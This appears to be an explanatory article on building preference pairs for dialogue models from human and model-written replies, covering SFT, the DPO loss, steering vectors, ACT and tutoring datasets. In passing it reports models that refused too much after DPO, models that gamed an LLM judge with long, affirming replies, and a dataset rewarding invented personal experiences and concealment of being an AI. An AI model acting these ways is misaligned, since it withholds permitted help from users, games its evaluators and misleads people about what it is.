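# Building preference data for dialogue models from human and model-written responses

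## Dialogue turns, fine-tuning and preference pairs

A dialogue model is a language model that writes the next turn of a conversation. Developers start from a base model, trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model may well respond to a quiz question with another question instead of an answer, because quiz questions usually appear in groups in its training text (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Developers then train the model further so that it learns to reply. According to *WildTrace* (2026), this training usually combines imitation of good replies, learning from comparisons between two replies, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and receives a score for them.

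A model can be fine-tuned to imitate people using only recorded conversations, but training it on preferences also requires a second reply to compare with each recorded one. The fine-tuned model is a convenient source of these replies. Each resulting pair has one reply written by a person and one by the model, and the person's is usually marked as better. A short invented conversation is enough to introduce the notation for these pairs.

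### Utterance, context and reply

Suppose a student solving 3n + 4 = 19 writes to an online tutor, "i got 5 but i guessed". The tutor answers, "Good guess! How could you check it?" The student replies, "put it back in?", and the tutor writes, "Yes. So what is 3 × 5 + 4?"

The text of each turn is an utterance, so this conversation has four. The dialogue context of the tutor's last utterance is everything a model would see before writing in the tutor's place: the instruction to act as a maths tutor, the equation and the three earlier utterances. A reply is any text that could come next in that context, whether the tutor or a model wrote it. "Well done! Always remember to check your work." is still a reply, though a poor one, because the student has not checked anything yet. The tutor's first utterance is a reply in one training example and part of the context in the next, so a conversation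 with ten tutor turns can supply ten examples.

The model receives all this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on training from human feedback, describes the usual format. Special marker tokens separate the turns and give each a role: system for the instructions, user for the person typing, and assistant for the model. In tutoring data, the student has the user role and the tutor has the assistant role. The sequence ends just after a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues it until it produces an end marker.

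### Log-probability and supervised fine-tuning

At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the context and on the part of the reply already written. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms and add. For a context $x$ and a reply $y$ of $m$ tokens,

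$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ stands for its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $y_{<j}$ is the reply up to token $j$. A three-token reply whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 has probability 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6, in natural logarithms. The context affects every term in the sum, but its own tokens add no terms.

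A reply's total log-probability depends heavily on its length, because no token's log-probability is above zero and so adding a token can never raise the total. Seven tokens with probability one half each total about −5, and 29 of them total about −20. Dividing by the number of tokens would compensate for this, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that it is unclear how one would then sample replies from the adjusted scores.

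Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the imitation step. It adjusts the weights to make recorded replies more probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

the average, over the recorded examples, of minus the log-probability of the reply. Pretraining uses the same loss. The difference lies in the data and in the masking: the context tokens drop out of the loss, so a tutoring model learns to predict tutors and not students. The effect shows quickly. In an exercise that the RLHF Book sets its readers, a small base model rambles and repeats the prompt at first, and after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops.

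Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that the SFT loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution over replies matches the distribution in the data. If the data comes from twenty tutors and the context doesn't identify them, that distribution is a mixture of all twenty.

SFT also uses no information about which replies are worse. Chen, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained models on the preferred replies from comparison datasets, then checked how often each model gave the preferred reply a higher probability than the rejected one. The share did not rise significantly, which is unsurprising because the fine-tuning data did not include the rejected replies.

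### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of one context $x$ and two replies to it, a preferred one $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for winning and losing). In the example, $y_w$ could be the tutor's question about 3 × 5 + 4 and $y_l$ the premature "Well done!"

In a preference pair, one reply must be marked as preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from a procedure in which an SFT model writes both replies and human labellers choose between them. Lambert reports in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a strong language model now makes this choice in most of the popular datasets. When a pair combines a recorded human utterance with a model output, the human utterance may be marked as preferred simply because a person wrote it, without anyone comparing the two.

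To learn from pairs one needs an assumption about how preferences arise. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the chance of winning depend on the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 3 higher has about a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them.

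### The DPO loss

Before direct preference optimization (DPO), developers fitted a separate reward model to the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. To keep it from drifting into nonsense, they charged a penalty for distance from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

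Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the SFT model itself. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of that distance. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best model takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies up the replies with high rewards. $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. It is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it far too expensive to compute in practice. Rafailov and colleagues got around it by solving for the reward instead. Write $\Delta_\pi(y)$ for the difference between a reply's log-probability under some model $\pi$ and under the reference model:

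$$\Delta_\pi(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The reward is then

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, \Delta_{\pi^*}(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the context. Both replies in a pair share their context, and Bradley-Terry looks only at the difference between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains, with the model in training $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, is the DPO loss:

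$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\, \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Each $\Delta$ is a reply's log-probability under the model being trained minus its log-probability under the reference model. The quantity inside $\sigma$, the margin, is the preferred reply's $\Delta$ minus the dispreferred reply's $\Delta$, all multiplied by $\beta$. A program therefore needs four log-probabilities per pair. It can compute the reference model's two in advance because that model never changes.

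Take a pair with beta at 0.1 and these log-probabilities:

| Reply | Reference model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −20 | −18 | +2 |
| Dispreferred | −5 | −6 | −1 |

The two models are identical at the start of training, so both changes and the margin are zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.693. After the changes in the table, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, and the loss falls to about 0.554.

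With beta at 1, the changes in the table would give the same pair a margin of 3 and a loss of only 0.049. How strongly a pair affects the weights depends partly on the factor $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at 0.5. After these changes, the factor would still be 0.43 at beta 0.1, but at beta 1 it would have dropped to 0.05, and the pair would have little further effect on training. Reaching that point at beta 0.1 takes a combined change of 30 instead of 3, so a smaller beta allows the model to change more. The number and size of the training steps matter too, because the loss on a single pair keeps falling towards zero for as long as the margin grows. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe training a small chat model at the video company Bilibili. They set beta to 0.1, went through their pairs once and used a learning rate a tenth of the one they had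 used for SFT.

The loss can fall while the model still ranks the dispreferred reply higher. In the worked example the dispreferred reply, at −6, is still about 160,000 times more probable than the preferred one, at −18. Chen, Malladi and colleagues proved that if the reference model favours the dispreferred reply by a log-probability gap of $c$, the order reverses only when the loss on that pair falls below $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. Here $c$ is 15, so the threshold is about 0.201, well below the example's loss of 0.554. When the same researchers trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a standard set of human comparisons, it had reversed fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time its loss on held-out data was lowest.

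A falling loss also doesn't mean that the preferred reply has become more probable. Suppose its log-probability had dropped from −20 to −21 while that of the dispreferred reply dropped from −5 to −9. The margin would again be 0.3 and the loss again 0.554. Lambert describes this joint decline as one of the core problems of DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) explains that once the probability of the dispreferred reply approaches zero, the loss can keep improving whatever happens to the preferred one. The lost probability may shift to replies that appear in neither half of the data.

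### Steering vectors

Unlike SFT and DPO, a steering vector changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the developer adds to the activations at a chosen layer while the model is writing. Doubling the vector strengthens the effect, and subtracting it should produce the opposite behaviour.

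The older way to find a steering vector is to run the model on many pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, subtract one set of activations from the other, and take the mean. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that vectors made this way could fail even on the prompts used to compute them. They gave a Llama 2 chat model a question about buried gold, appended the answer that meant keeping it in secret, and added the vector for wealth-seeking, but the model still recommended honesty.

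Their alternative is to train the vector with the DPO loss. The model with the vector added takes the place of $\pi_\theta$, the same model without it takes the place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and training adjusts only the vector. They also flip the vector's sign at random during training and swap the preference with it, so that the negated vector produces the opposite behaviour. The method works with large models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports vectors trained this way, with beta at 0.1, for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) lists vectors trained on the ordinary language-modelling loss alongside those trained on preferences, so steering vectors can also be trained by imitating responses instead of comparing them.

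### Two replies by different authors

When one model writes both replies and a judge picks the better one, the replies are likely to be similar in most respects, and much of the difference between them is whatever the judge based its choice on. When a tutor writes one reply and a model writes the other, the pair also contains every difference between how that tutor and that model write. In the pair about 3n + 4 = 19, the tutor's reply asks a question and holds back praise, but it also contains a multiplication sign and no exclamation mark. The DPO loss has no term that separates the teaching from the punctuation, so training can use any difference that recurs across thousands of pairs to widen the margin between preferred and rejected replies.

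*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) labelled the same set of model-written reply pairs in two ways. Each pair had one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. When a reward model chose the preferred reply in each pair, training improved all the reported benchmark scores for two Llama models. When the stronger model's reply was always preferred, six of the eight scores were lower than before training, and the trained models picked up stylistic habits from the stronger model, such as using emojis.

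Another difficulty with human-written replies is that a model may assign them low probability, as the −20 in the worked example was meant to suggest. Li and colleagues paired human-written refusals of unsafe requests, as the preferred replies, with their SFT model's own outputs. The chat model began to refuse too much and lost some abilities, so they switched to refusals written by the SFT model. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that DPO's performance depends most on the quality of the preferred replies, which is an argument for keeping a good human utterance where one exists.

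A tutor's emojis and clipped sentences are noise when training a general assistant, but they are part of the target when training a model to sound like that tutor. Lee, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs*, trained a steering vector on pairs of this kind for the second purpose. The loss is computed the same way whatever the dispreferred reply represents, but the meaning of the contrast changes. If the reply is a fair sample of how tutors in general would have answered, the pair contrasts one tutor with the average tutor. If it is only what a fine-tuned model happens to produce, the pair may mostly contrast a person with a machine.

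## Human utterances as preferred responses and model outputs as dispreferred ones

Lee and colleagues always marked the tutor's real utterance as preferred over the fine-tuned model's reply. A label based only on who wrote the reply needs a justification. The natural one assumes that the goal of training is a model that replies as the speaker would, that the speaker's words express what the speaker wants to say at that point, and that any other source expresses it less well. If all three assumptions are true, the recorded utterance is better than every alternative, and nobody needs to read either reply to label the pair.

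### Testing the argument on a careless turn

Tutors mistype, misread and lose track of which chat they are in. Suppose the student solving 3n + 4 = 19 asks, "put it back in?", and the tutor replies, "Yes. 3 × 5 + 4 is 18, so not quite." The fine-tuned model, given the same context, writes, "Yes. What do you get?"

Whether a model should imitate a speaker's flaws depends on what the model is for. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to play the users of a mental health chatbot. The model was meant to be as negative and resistant as real users sometimes are, because a simulator that behaves too well doesn't expose the chatbot's failures. Such a model should reproduce awkward turns. A tutor for students shouldn't reproduce a wrong sum, so the premise has to be narrower, something like "this speaker's teaching, when it goes as intended, is the target".

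The other two premises are false here. The tutor wanted the student to confirm the answer but told the student that a correct answer was wrong. The model's reply is closer to what the tutor meant than the tutor's own words.

Some human turns in real datasets are poor examples for a model to learn from. *Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun et al., 2024) describes two from CoSQL, a set of crowdsourced conversations in which a user asks an assistant for information from a database. In one, the person playing the assistant told the user, "You should ask at least 3 questions", which was left over from the crowdworkers' instructions. In the other, the assistant asked a clarifying question before the user had requested anything. Using either turn as the preferred response trains the model towards it. One such mistake among thousands of pairs probably does little harm, but if many workers make the same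 mistake for the same reason, DPO learns it.

The second premise is more plausible when people write to show what they want. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) finds that a few demonstrations can give a strong signal of one person's preferences, though it also suggests that their quality matters. A turn in a live chat is weaker evidence, since the person typed it to keep the conversation going and may not have thought about how to phrase it.

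The third premise depends on what "any other source" is. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistant models simulate users poorly when prompted to, and that a model trained on real users' utterances does better. The premise therefore seems to hold when the other source is a prompted assistant, but it is less certain when that source is a model already trained on the speaker's own dialogues.

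### Preferred as the target and preferred as the better reply

"Preferred" can mean that a reply came from the person the model should imitate or that it is the better of the two, so a label can be right in one sense and wrong in the other.

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), human evaluators chose model-written utterances over human-written ones in 66% of trials. If those trials were turned into preference pairs that always labeled the human utterance as preferred, the evaluators would disagree with about two-thirds of the labels, even though every label would correctly identify which utterance a person wrote. *HumT DumT* (2025) found that, in existing preference datasets, the replies users preferred sounded less human-like overall than the ones they rejected, except for greetings. Developers who want a generally better assistant therefore can't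 assume that the human reply is better, although it doesn't need to be if their goal is to model a particular tutor.

Training a model to match what a person said, as scored by an LLM judge, can make real human replies less probable under the model. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) tested this approach on a 3-billion-parameter model with about 11,000 everyday conversations. The judge compared each generated reply with the recorded one and rewarded it for having the same meaning and keeping the same information. The judge's scores rose throughout training, but the mean log-probability of real human replies fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 when the model reasoned before replying. Plain SFT on the recorded replies raised the mean log-probability to −1.72.

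Gandhi and colleagues then showed two annotators a model's reply and the recorded human reply, without saying which was which, and asked them to choose the more natural one. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons and the SFT model 47.25%. The judge-trained models won none, because they had learned to write long replies full of needless affirmation. The judge had only 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have been harder to exploit. Still, training moved the models away from the human replies even though the judge had those replies for comparison. Annotators found the SFT model's reply more natural than the human's almost half the time, which also bears on the third premise.

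Preference pairs can train a model to predict what a person will say without including that person's words. In *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance*, Wang, Ning and colleagues (2026) wanted to suggest a user's next message before the user typed it. They object to learning these messages word for word because they can contain details that almost nobody else will need, such as a request for apartments at 1,320 to 1,380 dollars a month. In their method, a language model reasons about the user's intentions and predicts the next message, and the recorded message is used only to check the prediction. If the two are close in meaning, the prediction and its reasoning are preferred, and a copy corrupted with intentions from later in the conversation is dispreferred. If they are far apart, the prediction is dispreferred and a corrected version is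 preferred.

Zhu and colleagues also left human text out of their preference pairs, using the simulator to write both replies. They trained a classifier to distinguish real chatbot sessions from simulated ones, identified the simulated messages that most affected its ability to do so, and sampled eight alternatives for each. The preferred reply had to make the classifier rate the session as more likely to be real, and the dispreferred reply had to lower that rating.

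These methods avoid pairing a human-written reply with a model-written one, so the two replies in a pair have more in common. They also discard the exact wording, which is reasonable for predicting what users want. It is a poor choice for imitating a tutor, because much of what there is to learn is how the tutor words things.

### How developers make the dispreferred reply

With the human utterance fixed as the preferred reply, the developer still has to choose its opponent.

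Sampling from a model fine-tuned on the same dialogues gives the dispreferred responses closest to the tutor's. The model has already learned roughly how long a tutor's turn is, what the lessons cover and how informal the chat is, so those differences shrink. The remaining differences are a mixture of this tutor's habits and the model's own faults, such as repeating a question that the student has already answered. Chen, Deng and colleagues use the same construction in self-play fine-tuning to improve a model in general.

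Replies from a general model that has never seen the dialogues are easier to distinguish from human ones. They tend to be longer, more formal and more explanatory, and a model trained on such pairs learns these general differences before it learns anything about an individual. This is useful for some purposes. StyleVector, a method for personalising text, derives a writer's style from the contrast with generic model text. If the general model is also weak, the trained model learns competence from the pairs as well. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a project on language tutoring for low-resource languages, took its preferred replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro and its rejected ones, which were meant to be wrong, misleading or off-topic, from small Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models. No human tutor wrote either side, so any style its models learned along with the correct answers was Gemini's.

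A developer can also create dispreferred responses by keeping the same model and changing its instructions. Giving the model another speaker's persona, a short description of who is talking, produces a reply that suits the conversation but comes from the wrong person. The developer can instead tell the model to perform a different dialogue action from the recorded speaker's, such as answering where the speaker asked a question.

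| How the dispreferred reply is made | Main contrast with the human utterance | What else gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from a model fine-tuned on the same dialogues | One speaker against the mix of speakers | The model's mistakes |
| Reply from a general model | The conversation's register against assistant prose | Length, formality, differences in ability |
| Reply with another speaker's persona | One speaker's facts or traits against another's | Human against machine wording |
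| Reply that performs the wrong action | Asking against telling, for example | Human against machine wording |

Dispreferred replies can also come from human utterances. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) used CHILDES, a collection of conversations between children and caregivers. It paired an appropriate reply with a random one of about the same number of tokens, both taken from the collection. Since both replies are human and similar in length, a model has to learn which one fits the context. In a second version, a Llama model wrote the appropriate replies and the dispreferred ones were still random human utterances, which reverses the usual arrangement. Another option is to remove a single style cue from the speaker's own utterance and use the result as the dispreferred reply.

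### Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training

Chen, Sun and colleagues devised Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) in 2024 to teach small models when to ask a clarifying question. Each assistant turn in their data performs one of two actions, clarify or answer. ACT first builds a set of pairs:

1. Take an assistant turn from the dataset as the winning reply and note its action.
2. Select the opposite action.
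3. Prompt a strong model, Gemini Ultra 1.0, to write a reply that performs the opposite action in the same context. This is the losing reply.

In one of their examples, a user reading a passage on philosophy asks what materialism contrasts with. The passage supports two answers, so the recorded assistant asks which one the user means. Gemini's dispreferred reply is fluent and drawn from the passage, but it guesses which answer the user wants.

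Chen, Sun and colleagues use the strongest available model to write the losing reply because it gives them more control over which action the reply performs. Earlier work had found that large models can follow an instruction to perform a particular action more faithfully than the utterances in many crowdsourced datasets match their own action labels. A weaker model or a crowdworker might write a clarifying question when the pair needs an answer. A strong model is also less likely to write a clumsy or false reply, which would teach the dialogue model to avoid clumsiness and falsehood along with the wrong action.

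The second phase changes the pairs during training. For each context, the model being trained writes a reply, and a classifier checks whether it takes the right action. If it doesn't, the reply replaces Gemini's as the dispreferred response. If it does, a simulated user continues the conversation until the model gives an answer. A conversation that reaches the correct answer replaces the dataset's utterance as the preferred response, and one that fails becomes the dispreferred response. ACT therefore treats the dataset's utterance as a good example of the right action rather than as the target.

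The researchers tested ACT on Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives results on PACIFIC, a set of conversations about financial reports, after training on only 50 conversations. The first column of scores is macro F1, which measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering, with equal weight on the rarer action. The other scores measure how much the model's words and numbers overlap with the correct ones.

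| Training | Choice of action | Immediate reply | Final answer | Final answer after a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's turns | 69.0 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 43.5 |
| DPO, larger Gemini model preferred to smaller | 59.4 | 41.6 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| ACT with random actions | 63.2 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 32.8 |
| ACT with the original pairs only | 74.8 | 61.5 | 59.1 | 40.5 |
| ACT with the model's own replies, no simulated user | 81.4 | 60.8 | 60.2 | 50.1 |
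| Full ACT | 82.2 | 62.8 | 61.9 | 57.2 |

The row with only the original pairs is the most informative about human-versus-model pairs. It uses ordinary DPO, with the dataset's turn preferred and a model's wrong action dispreferred. Compared with SFT, it improves the choice of action by 5.8 points and the immediate reply by 3.7, but the final answers get slightly worse. The model learned from the fixed pairs when to ask, but not what to do with the user's response. Random actions left the model worse than SFT on every measure, so the gain comes from contrasting the right action with the wrong one.

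Most of the remaining improvement in the choice of action came from including the model's own replies in the pairs. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that a losing reply from another model may be unlike anything the trained model would write, which makes the example too easy. In *Learning to clarify*, a later summary for Google's research blog, Chen and Sun (2025) add that the gap between the two models may be too large for fixed pairs to overcome. A related explanation is that every winner in the fixed set comes from the dataset and every loser from Gemini, so a model can tell them apart by style without considering whether the question was ambiguous. That shortcut works less well once the model's own replies appear among both winners and losers.

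ACT's advantage was largest with little data. With 250 PACIFIC conversations, ACT scored 89.6 on choosing actions and SFT scored 86.9. On AmbigSQL, where the assistant writes database queries, ACT's final query gave the correct result 43.6% of the time after training on 50 conversations, compared with 21.9% for SFT. With 250 conversations, ACT reached 52.3% and SFT 51.0%, while SFT on all 14,000 conversations reached 63.1%. Gemini wrote the clarifying questions in AmbigSQL, so many of the preferred responses in that task weren't human either. On a third task, answering questions about reading passages, SFT with 100 conversations chose actions slightly better by macro F1, but ACT's final answers were closer to the correct ones.

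### Swapped personas

*Persona-Consistent Dialogue Generation via Pseudo Preference Tuning* (Takayama et al., 2025) builds preference pairs from dialogues in which each speaker has a persona, such as a nurse who owns two dogs. The preferred reply is the reference reply from the dataset. The dispreferred reply is the one the response model generates when the correct persona is replaced with one from a different, randomly chosen dialogue. After DPO on these pairs, the model's replies were more consistent with the persona and more natural than those of models trained with SFT or with reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for following logically from the persona.

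The method needs no annotators, and swapping personas produces the intended contrast when a reply depends on the persona. If the other speaker asks about pets, for example, the human reply about the speaker's two dogs is preferred to a model reply about someone else's cat. But many turns have nothing to do with anyone's persona. If the question is what time the film starts, a nurse's persona and an accountant's will yield much the same reply, so the pair contrasts only the dataset's wording with the model's. Random swapping produces both kinds of pair and labels them the same way.

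*PersoDPO* (Afzoon et al., 2026) instead builds persona pairs from the evaluations of several language models. On a dataset of persona-based conversations, its model did better than one trained with a standard version of DPO.

Swapping personas is also harder when they have no written descriptions. The data that Lee and colleagues used contains each tutor's dialogues but no description of the tutor, so a developer would first have to describe each tutor or train a model on another tutor's turns. Either approach adds a new source of error to the dispreferred reply.

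### Human-like data without human replies

In January 2025 Çalık and Akkuş released a dataset of 10,884 preference pairs for making models sound more human, described in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025). Llama 3 405B wrote the questions, and Llama 3 70B wrote both the preferred "human-like" replies and the rejected formal ones. The system prompt for the preferred replies told the model to chat as if with a friend, use contractions, share stories, crack jokes and not mention being an AI. The prompt for the rejected replies asked for formal, neutral and precise language. Çalık and Akkuş used synthetic text because they lacked good human-written data.

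The same model wrote both responses in each of these pairs from different prompts, so the preferred responses are the model's imitation of human conversation, not human writing. In one pair, the preferred reply passes on advice from the speaker's grandmother, while the rejected reply explains that a language model has no personal experiences. This pair rewards both warmth and made-up personal experiences.

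Çalık and Akkuş trained three chat models on the pairs with DPO, setting beta to 0.1. They then asked volunteers, mostly high school students who weren't native English speakers, which of two replies seemed more human-like. The volunteers chose the trained model over its original version 89.6% of the time for Llama 3 8B, 89.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 79.6% for Mistral Nemo. Scores on most other tests barely changed, but scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell by 9.1, 3.0 and 9.3 points respectively.

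The training changed the models' tone. Since the volunteers only compared one model with another, their votes can't show whether the new tone is close to how a person would have answered. Gandhi and colleagues included real replies in their comparison, and the models trained to please a judge lost every time.

*HAL* (2026) also trains on model-written text but uses a score instead of the two prompts. Several models produced 12,600 dialogues, seven for each of 1,800 personas. GPT-5 rated each dialogue for human-likeness, and the higher-rated dialogue in each of 7,175 pairs became the preferred one. These ratings give some check on whether the preferred side seems more human, at least to GPT-5.

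### One context with four dispreferred replies

In the earlier example, a student has guessed that n is 5 in 3n + 4 = 19 and asks, "put it back in?" The preferred response is the tutor's real reply, this time without the mistake: "Yes. So what is 3 × 5 + 4?" Any of the four invented replies below could be the dispreferred response.

| Source | Dispreferred reply | What the pair would teach |
|---|---|---|
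| Model fine-tuned on the same tutors | "Yes, well done! What do you get?" | Hold back the praise and write out the sum |
| General model | "Great question! Substituting your value into the equation is an excellent way to check it. 3(5) + 4 = 15 + 4 = 19, so n = 5 is correct! Would you like to try another?" | Be brief, skip the compliment and leave the arithmetic to the student |
| Model with a cheerful tutor's persona | "Yesss 🎉 pop the 5 in and tell me what comes out 😊" | Drop the emojis and the playful spelling |
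| Strong model told to answer instead of ask | "Yes. 3 × 5 + 4 is 19, so 5 is right." | Ask for the result instead of giving it |

The general model's reply differs from the tutor's in the most ways, so it gives the least evidence about which differences matter. Training on that pair would teach the model to leave the arithmetic to the student, but almost any tutor's reply would be preferred to the general model's for the same reasons. The cheerful tutor also leaves the arithmetic to the student, so training on that pair would not teach this behavior. Only the fine-tuned model's reply contrasts this tutor with tutors in general, and the contrast is weak because the same tutor might well have written "well done" on another day. A preference for holding back praise would have to recur across many of the tutor's pairs before it counted as a habit.

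The wrong-action pair is the cleanest of the four because its two replies are about equally long and plain and share most of their words. It would also do the most damage if the tutor had in fact made the mistake. If the preferred reply were "3 × 5 + 4 is 18, so not quite", both replies would give the student the result, and the clearest remaining difference would be that the dispreferred reply has the sum right.

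## Labelling pairs by source and by judgement

A source label depends only on who wrote each reply. For example, it might always mark a tutor's reply as preferred, even if the arithmetic in it is wrong. A judged label depends on what the replies contain or lead to, and can come from a person, a model or a measured outcome. With judged labels, the same tutor's replies can be preferred in one pair and rejected in another.

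### What the labels cost and where they go wrong

Source labels cost almost nothing. A developer with 11,000 recorded tutor turns can build a full set of pairs by sampling one model reply for each turn. Labels based on judgement cost more because a judge has to assess every candidate, and the expense can limit the size of the dataset. In *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) built judged pairs from only 483 of the 1,809 dialogues available for training to save on labelling.

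When a source label is wrong about quality, the error always favours the human response, so collecting more pairs doesn't cancel these errors out. Judged labels contain errors in both directions, because judges are inconsistent and annotators disagree. Some of that noise averages out over thousands of pairs, but a judge's systematic biases, such as favouring long answers or tidy formatting, remain.

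Labelling by source and labelling by judgement give different results for an exchange in Scarlatos and colleagues' test data. Chloe buys chocolate-dipped strawberries at 50 dollars a dozen and sells them at 30 dollars a half dozen. The student worked out that each dozen brings in 60 dollars, but called this the profit. The human tutor replied that it wasn't the profit, because Chloe had to buy the strawberries, and told the student to try again. A trained model asked the student to halve 50 dollars to find what half a dozen had cost her.

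Labelling by source makes the tutor's reply the preferred one. The model's reply scores higher on the researchers' measures, with a predicted 84% chance that the student's next answer would be correct, against 33% for the tutor's, and a teaching score of 10 out of 10, against 4. The model's reply is probably better for a student who has already gone wrong twice, since it gives the student something definite to do. But that task, halving 50, is easy to get right, and the student was only one subtraction away from the profit on a dozen.

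### Scoring tutors' and models' replies together

Scarlatos and colleagues wanted to train a small model to teach well, whoever it ended up sounding like. They started from MathDial, a set of tutoring dialogues in which crowdworkers play the tutors and GPT-3.5 plays the students. For each tutor turn they did the following:

1. They collected four candidates: the human tutor's utterance, one from GPT-4o, one from Llama 3.1 8B and one from Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o's prompt contained the criteria for a good utterance, while the two Llama models only had a general instruction to act as a maths tutor. The smallest model was there mainly to supply poor replies.
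2. They predicted the student's next answer with LLMKT, a language model trained to estimate from the dialogue whether a student will get the next step right. Given one turn that a student answered correctly and one that a student got wrong, it ranks the correct one higher 76% of the time.
3. They had GPT-4o check the utterance for accuracy, progress, identification of the error, useful hints, withholding of the final answer and encouragement. GPT-4o then gave an overall score from 1 to 10.
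4. They combined the prediction and the overall score into a single number.
5. They compared the candidates two at a time. If the combined scores differed by more than 0.1, the higher-scoring candidate became the preferred reply. Otherwise they formed no pair.

The combined score is

$$s = \lambda y + (1-\lambda)\, r,$$

where $y$ is the predicted probability of a correct answer, $r$ is the teaching score rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the student's answer, normally 0.5. In the strawberry example, GPT-4o also wrote a reply, which scored 0.59 for the student's answer and 10 for teaching. If rescaling means dividing by ten, the human tutor's reply has a combined score of 0.365 and GPT-4o's has 0.795, so GPT-4o's would easily be preferred. Its full marks came from GPT-4o itself, although Scarlatos and colleagues object that the reply gives away half of the solution.

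The procedure produced 9,662 training pairs from about 3,080 turns, or about three pairs per turn, roughly half of the six possible with four candidates. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's utterances, then used the result as the reference model for DPO, with beta set to 0.1.

| Source of the tutor's utterances | Predicted correct answers | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
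| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| Llama after SFT on human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| Llama after SFT on GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
| The same model after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

DPO raised the predicted share of correct answers well above GPT-4o's, with a teaching score almost as high as GPT-4o's. Imitating the human tutors gave the lowest teaching score, below the tutors' own. Many of the tutors' utterances are short and simply ask the student to retry.

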